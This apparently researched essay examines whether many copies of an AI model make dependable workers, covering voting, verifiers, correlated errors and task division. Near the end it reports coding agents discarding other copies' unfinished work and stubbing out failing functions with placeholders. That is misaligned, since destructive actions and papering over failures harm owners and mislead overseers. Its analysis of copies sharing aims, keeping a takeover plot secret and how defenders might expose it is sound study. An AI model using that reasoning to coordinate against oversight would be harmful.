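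Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model, and required the winning answer to lead by 3 votes. Every move was right. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and the sample answers show the model mistaking the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The extra votes eventually produced the right move, but if the misreading had been slightly more common, it could have won the vote and ruined the whole run.

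This is strong evidence against the claim that language models inevitably go wrong over long tasks. But the puzzle is an unusually favourable case. The researchers gave the model a known procedure for solving it, so the model never had to work out what to do. Each move depends only on the current position and the previous move. Correct answers are always identical, which makes votes easy to count, and the researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure the error rate in advance. A short program could also solve the puzzle without AI.

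Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say they were testing whether models can carry out a plan, not devise one, and they leave open which important problems people can break into such small steps. In a preliminary experiment, MAKER had to split up the work itself. It multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and six-digit pairs with 95 percent accuracy, but multiplication also has a known procedure.

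A later theoretical paper, *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), treats MAKER as an example of the general principle that splitting up a task and cross-checking the parts can keep errors close to zero. But its theory doesn't cover copies that debate an answer, because their messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. A year of business or research would involve many questions that copies would have to debate because they couldn't settle them just by checking whether two moves match.

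### Ten thousand attempts at the same problem

When nobody can supply the procedure, a copy may still find the answer by trying many times. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), using models that are now long out of date. With one attempt per problem, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent of SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults. With 250 attempts, it fixed 56 percent at least once, compared with 43 percent for the best single-attempt system of the time. Automatic tests decided which fixes worked.

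Repeated attempts could also cost less than using a better model. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek solved 29.6 percent of the problems for about $11 in total, while one attempt per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the same software, solved 26.7 percent for $51.

But most of the extra attempts went to problems that Gemma-2B, a small Google model, had almost no chance of solving. Its average success rate on a set of competitive programming problems was 0.02 percent per attempt. If every problem had the same success rate, 10,000 attempts at each would have solved about 86 percent of them. They solved 7.1 percent, so the model's few successes must have been concentrated on a small share of the problems.

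Brown and colleagues also gave models mathematical word problems with no automatic way to check the answers. When they raised the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But when majority voting or a model that scored the answers had to choose one answer to each problem, the best result rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. The copies nearly always produced a right answer, but these methods often failed to choose it.

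### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

Most verifiers make mistakes. Suppose that a copy is right 10 percent of the time, and that the verifier accepts every right answer but also 10 percent of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.53

More attempts make it more likely that the verifier will accept something, but each accepted answer still has only a 53 percent chance of being right. The result depends on how often the copy is right and how often the verifier accepts a wrong answer:

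| Chance that one attempt is right | Verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Verifier errors are a serious problem for the idea that a million copies could succeed at an almost impossible task. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a verifier that accepts only one in a thousand wrong answers will still pass about a thousand wrong answers for every right one.

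Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on simple programming tasks. They let models retry until their code passed a benchmark's original tests, then checked that code with a much more thorough set of hidden tests. Weaker models were more likely to write code that passed the first set and failed the second. One such program, meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list, wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they used only whole numbers. For many of the weaker models, code that had passed the original tests was still correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so these models could not match GPT-4o however many times they retried.

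They also accounted for the harm done by wrong answers. When accepting a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right answer did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if attempts were free. Copies solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and further attempts at the hard tasks that remain are more likely to produce wrong answers that are accepted. If wrong answers did enough harm, it was best not to use the model at all.

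Those models are old too, but later work finds the same pattern. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirms on three programming benchmarks that a model's accuracy is linked to how often its wrong answers pass. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted and found that a larger share were wrong when the problem had needed more attempts. Language models that did the same rechecking underestimated how many were wrong, which is a bad sign for replacing the human checkers with more copies.

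Verifiers also reject right answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the example of a grading program for school mathematics that looks for the words "The answer is" and marks many correct solutions wrong because they use different words. Such rejections mean more attempts, and if the verifier also accepts some wrong answers, they reduce the share of accepted answers that are right. If the verifier in the 53 percent example also rejected half of the right answers, only 36 percent of accepted answers would be right.

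Owners can spend some of their computing power on better checks instead of more attempts. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, models the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts as

δ = δ₀ × (w ÷ w₀)^(−a)

Here w is the computing power spent on checking each answer, δ₀ is the share of wrong answers accepted at a starting level w₀, and a determines how quickly that share falls as checking increases. Raising accuracy from 53 to 92 percent in the example requires cutting wrong acceptances tenfold. That takes ten times as much checking if a is 1, and a hundred times as much if a is 0.5. The paper calls this model stylised. If the verifier has a blind spot, extra checking may not help at all.

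### From reliability to headcount

These calculations can convert a number of copies into an equivalent number of dependable workers. Epoch estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers. Suppose, for illustration, that each one succeeds at a certain kind of job 10 percent of the time. If 22 of them attempt each job at once and a perfect verifier picks out any success, the 7 million do the work of about 318,000 workers who each succeed 90 percent of the time.

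Other methods give different totals:

| Method | Attempts per job | Equivalent workers | Share of results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 voters, each right 70% of the time | 11 | 636,000 | 92% |
| 22 attempts at once, perfect verifier | 22 | 318,000 | 90% |
| Up to 22 attempts in turn, perfect verifier | about 9 | 776,000 | 90% |
| Retries until a verifier accepts, with 10% of wrong answers accepted | about 5 | 1.3 million | 53% |
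| MAKER's method, each answer right 99.9% of the time | 3 per step | 2.3 million | 95% of million-step jobs |

Making the attempts one after another more than doubles the number of workers, because the copies can stop as soon as an attempt succeeds. But a job may then take up to 22 times as long, so 318,000 is the better figure for urgent work.

The imperfect verifier seems to supply more workers than the perfect one only because it lets copies stop sooner, often with a wrong answer. With either verifier, 7 million attempts produce about 700,000 correctly done jobs. The imperfect one also passes about 630,000 jobs that were done wrongly, and nobody knows which ones those are.

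Poor reliability alone doesn't defeat the headcount argument when the work can be checked well. Dividing Karnofsky's 300 million copies by 22 still leaves 13.6 million workers, more than four times the personnel of the US armed forces. Epoch's uncertainty about its count is also far larger than a factor of 22. But without good checks, no number of retries produces dependable workers.

### Which work is cheap to check

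Very few verifiers never accept a wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues list 20 papers that used verifiers with language models. They class only eight of the verifiers as perfect, and all eight were programs that check formal mathematical proofs. Checks for other work vary a great deal in cost and quality:

| Work | Usual check | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Proof-checking program | Low | The formal statement may not match the intended problem |
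| Making a program faster | Run it and time it | Low | Faster code may break something nobody tested |
| Writing software | Automatic tests | Low once someone has written them | Tests miss unusual cases |
| Research written in ordinary language | Expert or another model | High for an expert | A plausible error can pass |
| Strategy and negotiation | Wait for the result | Very high | Results come late, and luck affects them |

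Even software tests can be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite could give different results when run twice on the same code.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to doing economic theory with AI, describes using one model to look for faults in another's work when there is no automatic check. Some of the reviewing model's objections are mistaken, so a person has to sort through them. If both models accept the same false step in a proof, the error goes unnoticed.

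When people check the AI's work, the time they have for checking limits the number of retries, as in Demirer and colleagues' model. If a copy succeeds 10 percent of the time, a person has to check ten attempts on average to get one success. If each check takes a tenth as long as doing the job by hand, the person saves no time, even if running the AI costs nothing.

Some of the work in Karnofsky's scenario is easy to check. Copies looking for more efficient ways to use hardware can time the results, and copies trying to earn money can see whether a customer has paid. Extra copies would therefore be most useful for increasing their own numbers. It is much harder to check whether a human ally will keep a secret, whether investigators have noticed something, or whether a plan for taking power would work. Copies could vote on such questions, but if most of them were wrong, adding voters would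 make the wrong answer more likely to win.

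## Whether copies of one model fail together

If each copy is right 70 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 11 copies is right 92 percent of the time. Copies of one model rarely meet that condition. Their errors are correlated, meaning they fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

### Where shared mistakes come from

A model's weights determine how likely each next token is after a given text. All copies have the same weights, so copies that receive the same question start with the same probabilities. They can still answer differently because the software usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens.

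A vote among copies can correct occasional mistakes. But if the model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, every copy is most likely to give that same wrong answer, and adding more copies to the vote can't help.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of a model's error its copies share. They used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to know exactly. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 problems from 15 models, measured each error in powers of ten, and split it into three parts:

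error = overall bias + shared error on this question + random error of this answer

Averaging many answers shrinks only the random error. These errors were uncorrelated across copies, as they should be if each copy draws its answer separately. But for the median model, the error that copies shared on each question accounted for 90.6 percent of the variation in error.

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this explained only about 17 percent of the variation in shared error. The study doesn't identify the cause of the rest, which could be similar training text or peculiarities of the questions. Mistakes in the answer key also contribute, but the researchers found that they are not the main cause.

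### The effective number of copies

Suppose N copies estimate the same quantity, each with error variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) ÷ N

For N independent copies it would be σ² ÷ N. The effective number of copies is the number of independent copies that would do as well as the group:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

In the Fermi study, r was 0.906, so 30 copies were worth 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.10 independent ones. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ r and never exceeds it:

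| Error correlation r | 10 copies | 30 copies | 300 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 300 million |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 23 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.906 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a small group, reduces Karnofsky's 300 million copies to the equivalent of 100 independent ones.

The teams in the Fermi study did about as badly as the formula implies. A team of 30 copies had a typical error only 1.7 percent smaller than a single copy's, and the best team's was 5.4 percent smaller. Without the shared error and bias, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent. Raising the temperature made answers more varied but changed the team's error by about 1 percent at most. When copies in teams of five saw one another's answers and revised their own, the spread of their answers fell by 93 percent, but the shared error hardly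 changed.

These models were fairly small and had extended reasoning switched off, so r may be lower for the best current systems. But METR's more capable agents showed a similar pattern. In 83 percent of cases, their attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed.

The formula applies when copies work on the same question and somebody combines their answers, so it does not turn 300 million copies into 1.1 workers in general. If each copy writes a different program, 300 million copies still write 300 million programs, but correlation affects when they fail. If a thousand independent workers each handle one case per batch and fail 10 percent of the time, every batch will have about 100 failures. A thousand identical copies with the same failure rate might have no failures in nine batches and a thousand in the tenth, if every case in the tenth contains the same trap.

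### Why voting has a floor

When errors are correlated, the variance of an average never falls below r × σ², however many copies contribute. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive a similar floor for majority votes. In their model, each voter has a hidden score that decides its vote, and r is the correlation between those scores, which is a different measure from the r in the Fermi study. If each voter is right with probability p, above one half, the error rate of an unlimited number of voters is

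Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √r)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

| Correlation of hidden scores | Error floor if each voter is wrong 20% of the time | If each is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 6.2% | 0.001% |
| 0.6 | 13.9% | 0.13% |
| 0.9 | 18.8% | 0.71% |
| 1 | 20% | 1% |

Li and Hai estimated the correlations from 174,384 votes by 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model judged every item four times. Repeated votes by the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three votes from one model barely reduced the loss from mistakes. Votes by models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6.

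At a correlation of 0.84, an unlimited number of copies that are each right 70 percent of the time would together reach the right verdict only about 72 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for 11 independent copies.

Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a split vote. This can happen when voters' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, because unanimity may then mean that all the voters missed the same fault.

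Retrying has a floor as well, even with a verifier that never makes a mistake. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses a simple model in which a fraction π of tasks defeats everyone and each attempt at any other task fails independently with probability a. The chance that m attempts all fail is

π + (1 − π) × aᵐ

Suppose 5 percent of tasks defeat every copy and each copy independently fails at 5.3 percent of the rest, so that one copy fails about 10 percent of the time overall. Two copies would both fail on about 5.3 percent of tasks, and adding more copies could never lower the rate at which all of them fail below 5 percent. If all failures were independent, two copies would both fail on only 1 percent of tasks.

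### Different models also share mistakes

Using models from several developers ought to reduce shared failures, since the models have different weights. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how often different models make the same errors. In one of their datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

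Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Part of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, because two good models will often agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. If the rest reflects shared mistakes, then as models improve, a mixed group of them could become less useful for catching errors.

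Chen's own data cover 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of mid-2026. Every model failed on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2 percent), so no vote or other method of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8 percent. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a shared failure rate of only 2.1 percent, because how often two models fail together doesn't determine how often all of them do. The 5.2 percent estimate is uncertain because it rests on so few problems, and Chen's 95 percent interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent.

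The form of the question also affected whether the models failed together. At least one model answered each of 79 graduate-level science questions correctly when they were multiple-choice. When Chen removed the options and the models had to write their own answers, there were ten that every model got wrong. With only a few options, some model in a large group is likely to guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests can hide shared ignorance that would matter in most real jobs, which don't come with a list of options.

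A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so on about 14 percent the vote was wrong even though some model had chosen the right answer. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

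The weak models in the group don't explain the result. The worst scored 57.7 percent, but the average was about 75 percent, and a majority of 15 independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 98 percent of the time. Some of the shared failures occurred because a few questions depended on a document that the models did not receive.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers tried to rely on independent errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with human programmers and found that separately written programs often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the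 programmers interpreted ambiguous specifications in the same way and chose similar designs.

Nogueira and colleagues tested the same idea with 12 language models, which wrote solutions to 224 contest problems in five programming languages. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among the rest. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible gain.

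The researchers also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same basic mistake. They used overall properties of a grid, such as its size, when the task depended on how the values were arranged. So programs that fail on different inputs may still share a fault.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weaker ones, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. But one study looked at which tests a program failed and the other at which wrong answer a model chose, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models. In both studies, models from different sources still shared many more errors than chance would produce.

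### Ways to make errors less alike

Owners can mix models, but the gains so far are modest. In the Fermi study, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, which makes 30 answers equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6 percent compared with teams built from a single model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. In Chen's comparison, three models of similar quality scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average than three attempts by the best one. When the models differed in quality, voting usually did worse than the best model alone.

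A group of AI judges can be useful even when its effective number is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Such panels improve accuracy somewhat, but anyone who treats ten matching votes as ten separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

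Different instructions seem to help less than different models. In the programming study, varying the prompt had little effect. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each member of mixed-model teams its own way of breaking down a Fermi problem. Error fell by 4.6 percent, but the reduction was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Tools also have to fix the actual cause of the error. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had software do the multiplication, error went up because the models had chosen the wrong quantities to multiply.

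New information is more promising because it can change the answer that every copy would otherwise give. A copy that looks up a country's population no longer depends on a faulty memory of it, and other copies can use the same figure. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test such searches. Giving copies different sources could also make their errors less alike, if the sources don't repeat one another's mistakes.

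An outside check can remove shared errors because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. A proof-checking program rejects a false step even if every copy accepts it, and a laboratory measurement can contradict all of them. Another language model is a weaker check. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

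Copies are also more useful when most errors are random slips, as in the million-move puzzle, where the model had the right procedure and only occasionally misapplied it. In the Fermi study, pooling answers from 30 copies of one model reduced its error by 21.7 percent on a small set of questions about counting objects in containers, because its answers varied more between attempts. Owners can test for this by giving a model the same tasks several times. If it fails on different tasks each time, extra copies can help.

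### People share mistakes too

Human errors are also correlated, though simple calculations assume that people vote independently. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite research from 1986 showing that economic forecasters' errors overlap, which limits the benefit of averaging their forecasts. People also pull their estimates of quantities towards the middle of the range, as the models did. When people hear one another's guesses, their own guesses become more alike but no more accurate.

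This makes the disadvantage of copies smaller than the formula suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that the errors of human experts have a correlation of 0.3. An unlimited number of them would be worth 3.3 independent experts, compared with 1.1 for copies with a correlation of 0.906. On a single question, a million people would then be worth about three times as many independent experts as a million copies, rather than a million times as many.

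Some evidence suggests that people differ more from one another than AIs do. A 2008 experiment cited by Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging guesses from different people helps more than averaging repeated guesses from one person, and copies of one model are more like that one person. In a direct comparison cited by Kim and colleagues, Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. But that study measured how similar the responses were, not how often people and models made the same mistakes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which covers 15 models' forecasts on 254 questions, likewise describes human crowds as much more varied in background and expertise.

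### Shared errors and shared aims

Copies of one model may also share aims. If training gave a model a goal that conflicts with human interests, every copy would start with it, and the copies might cooperate without having to persuade one another. If training instead made the model unwilling to harm people, millions of copies might all refuse a harmful order. Shared errors are not evidence of shared aims, because two copies can misjudge the same X-ray without a common purpose. Copies that do share an aim may behave differently when they receive different instructions.

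Whether correlation weakens a group depends on what the group has to do. Suppose each of five copies has a 30 percent chance of success:

| | At least one succeeds | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent copies | 83% | 0.2% |
| Perfectly correlated copies | 30% | 30% |

Correlation between copies hurts when one success is enough, but it helps when every copy has to succeed, as in keeping a secret. Suppose each of a million plotters has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing a plot on a given day. The chance that at least one of them exposes it that day is 63 percent if their slips are independent, but only one in a million if they all face the same circumstances and respond to them identically.

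But the same similarity would help defenders. A question that led one copy to reveal the plot might work on all of them, and so might a trick that made one copy misread the situation. The copies could guard against this by bringing in models from other developers, but those models might not share the copies' aims, and any of them could report the plot.

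## Whether work can be divided to avoid weak spots

If every copy of a model fails at the same step, its owner can give that step to a different model, an ordinary program or a person. Dividing a job also keeps each copy's share short, so errors are less likely to build up. A well-organised group of agents might therefore finish jobs that no single copy could.

In a common arrangement, a planner agent splits the job into parts. Worker agents take a part each, reviewer agents look for faults, and the planner combines the results. The system may also send each part to the model or tool that suits it, such as a calculator for arithmetic. Often, though, all the agents are copies of one model with different instructions, so they lack the same skills.

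A job divides well when its parts depend little on one another and someone can test each part separately. It also needs clear interfaces, which are agreements about what each part receives and must deliver. Translating a thousand product descriptions is easy to divide, but writing a novel is hard to divide because a change in chapter two can make chapter twenty inconsistent.

Splitting a job also creates problems. A worker who sees only one part may not know the reason for an earlier decision. Two workers may edit the same file and undo each other's changes, or one may have to wait for the other to finish. The plan may also be wrong. If the planner produces a sound plan 80 percent of the time, the job can't succeed more often than that unless someone notices and fixes the bad plans.

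The number of communicating pairs can grow much faster than the group. If every agent exchanges messages with every other, 10 agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500. A hierarchy with one supervisor for every ten agents at each level needs only 111 supervisors for 1,000 workers. But instructions pass through three levels of supervisors, who can lose or distort parts of them at each level.

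### Gains and losses from teamwork

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a large controlled study at Google, compared single agents with four kinds of team. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. In one kind of team, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In another, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the other two, agents talked to one another, with a coordinator in one and without in the other. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

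| Task | Success with one agent | Change with a coordinator | Change when agents worked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | about 0 | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

These changes are relative, so the 81 percent gain in financial analysis means success rose from 35 to 63 percent. Across all teams and tasks, the average change was −0.3 percent.

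Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could study the news while others read company filings or assessed operations. Crafting in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but only the third agent's work was necessary, because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

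Teams also tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. If that pattern holds, better models will make teams less useful for today's tasks, though owners can give teams harder ones.

These results weaken the headcount argument less than they seem to, because the budget was fixed. Each team had to share an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, so every message between agents left fewer tokens for the task. Someone who runs millions of copies has more computing power as well as more agents. The experiment shows when splitting a small budget is wasteful, but not whether extra copies with their own budgets would help.

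The teams were also small. When Kim, Gu and colleagues tried groups of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and coordinated teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of web development, found that each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight, though token use doesn't measure the quality of the software. Neither study tested a hierarchy of hundreds or thousands of agents.

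Mixing models did not help much in a preliminary test on web research. Coordinated teams that mixed models scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams built only from the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated without a coordinator scored 2 points higher. But the researchers mostly varied the models' general ability, and to avoid a weak spot, a team needs a member that is good at the particular thing the others do badly.

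A formula fitted to all these results picked the best arrangement in 87 percent of the cases the researchers had held back. But it explained only about 37 percent of the variation in success, and two of the six tests used just 20 tasks each. The results are more useful for judging which jobs suit a team than for predicting how much a team will gain.

### When to hand over to a fresh agent

Models often do worse as the text in their context window grows, which is another reason to divide work. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this "attention tax" against a "handoff tax", the loss when one agent writes a note and a fresh agent carries on from it. Suppose that a fresh agent takes over after every step, and that the risk of failure rises steadily with the amount of text. Dividing the job is then better once the number of steps exceeds

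2 × (h + λs) ÷ (λk)

Here h is the handoff tax, λ is the rise in risk per token, s is the length of the note, and k is the number of tokens each step adds. Risk is −ln of the chance of success, which is close to the chance of failure when failures are rare.

In one example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, each note is 300 tokens, the risk of error rises by 0.000005 per token, and each handover adds 0.02. The formula gives a break-even point of 21.5 transactions, so one agent is better for up to 21, and using a fresh agent for each transaction is better from 22. On long ledgers, having each agent handle about √(2h ÷ (λk)) transactions, which is four or five here, is better still. If extra text did not affect accuracy, dividing the job would never help.

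Anchan and Sen then tried this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on 100 ledgers of each length. When a single agent did the whole ledger, its failure rate per transaction rose from under 3 percent at the start to about 71 percent once its context held more than 36,000 tokens. Replacing the agent every five transactions gave better results:

| Transactions | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, fresh agent every five |
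|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

They had predicted that dividing the work would start to help when a ledger reached about ten transactions, but they tested no ledger shorter than 20. Errors still built up even with fresh agents, and 90 percent of the longest ledgers ended with the wrong balance.

Only one agent worked on a ledger at a time, so the gain did not come from having more workers. A single agent that cleared its own context and continued from a note could benefit in the same way. The result supports organising long work carefully, but it does not show that a million copies can do more than one.

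The quality of the handover also limits how far work can be divided. In the million-move puzzle, each call received the complete position of the disks, so almost no information was lost. Few business projects can be described so completely in a short message.

Anchan and Sen also cite a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues, in which systems had to track investors' transactions through long price tables. Experts divided the task among agents that each dealt with one investor. This raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, but the older GPT-4o's only from 22.1 to 22.6. Anchan and Sen argue that dividing a task spares each agent a long context but doesn't help if the agent also fails at short steps. Frameworks that automatically organised the agents gained at most 6.6 points, so much of GPT-5's improvement depended on people who knew how to split the task.

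### How many researchers a problem can absorb

Even when work can be divided, there may not be enough useful parts to occupy every copy. The economist Philip Trammell (2026) applies this to research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A company that doubles its workers and machines can at least make twice as much of the same product, he points out, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced little more than one team would.

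He therefore adds a limit that standard models of growth leave out:

effective research effort = the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current methods can use in parallel

He calls what raises that second amount "parallelization technology", which includes simulators that let many researchers test ideas at once and tools for coordinating agents. His example is a factory that makes robots. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process.

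AI research has similar delays. In every training run, some calculations must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. Running fewer copies at higher speed, as Aschenbrenner suggested, would shorten the thinking between experiments but not the experiments themselves.

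The effect on an intelligence explosion, in which AI research speeds itself up, depends on how quickly people or AI systems improve these methods:

| Growth in the capacity for parallel research | Expected result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | An explosion, as in the standard models |
| Slower than research effort but faster than the technology being improved | A slower explosion |
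| Only enough for ordinary exponential growth | Possibly faster growth, but without endless acceleration |

This matters for the step in Karnofsky's argument where the copies increase their own numbers by making hardware more efficient. If current methods could use only a million researchers on that problem, the other 299 million copies would have to do something else. They could still earn money or work on other problems, so the limit applies to each field of research separately.

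Trammell doesn't estimate the limit, and he says hardly anyone has studied it. He thinks a shortage of research effort has usually been the tighter constraint. He also expects a large one-time gain from automation, since new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and results. Copies now share many biases, but he thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones. He suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

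### Two large software projects

Software companies have already had groups of copies do large jobs, and two engineers have described in detail how they organised them. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs code written in JavaScript. In May 2026 he used Claude to translate it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, whose rules prevent many memory errors. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had copies of Claude write a C compiler from scratch. (A compiler turns the code that programmers write into instructions a computer can run.)

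| | Bun translation | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at once | about 64 at peak | 16 |
| Time | 11 days | two weeks |
| Cost of running the models | about $165,000 | just under $20,000 |
| Size | 535,496 lines to translate | about 100,000 lines written |
| Main source of checks | Bun's existing tests | Existing compiler tests and another compiler, GCC |

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 50 workflows that repeated a cycle of writing, reviewing and correcting. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and had it write the answers into a guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude translated the code, two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume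 the code was wrong. They caught serious memory errors in code that looked plausible and compiled cleanly.

About two minutes into the main run, some copies issued commands that set aside or discarded other copies' unfinished work. Sumner had Claude change the instructions to forbid such commands, and divided the copies among four separate working folders. Later, some copies replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders instead of fixing them. Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed the process when he saw problems like these.

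The result passed all of Bun's tests on every supported system, and Sumner merged it. It still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most occurred where code looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. One instruction worked in the version for developers but disappeared from the version for users. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the outcome. But Willison (2026) checked his own installation of Claude Code and found evidence that it was using the new version, which supports Sumner's claim that the translation is in everyday use.

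Sumner thinks the same job would have taken three engineers about a year, or about 750 working days in total. If all 64 copies had run throughout the 11 days, they would have supplied about 700 copy-days. On those figures, a copy running around the clock did roughly as much in a day as one engineer. That is close to Karnofsky's assumption of one copy per person, but it depends on Sumner's guess about human labour, and the job suited the copies unusually well.

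Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project that had no planner. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared list, so that no other agent would take it. Some agents had special roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He says the tests have to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem.

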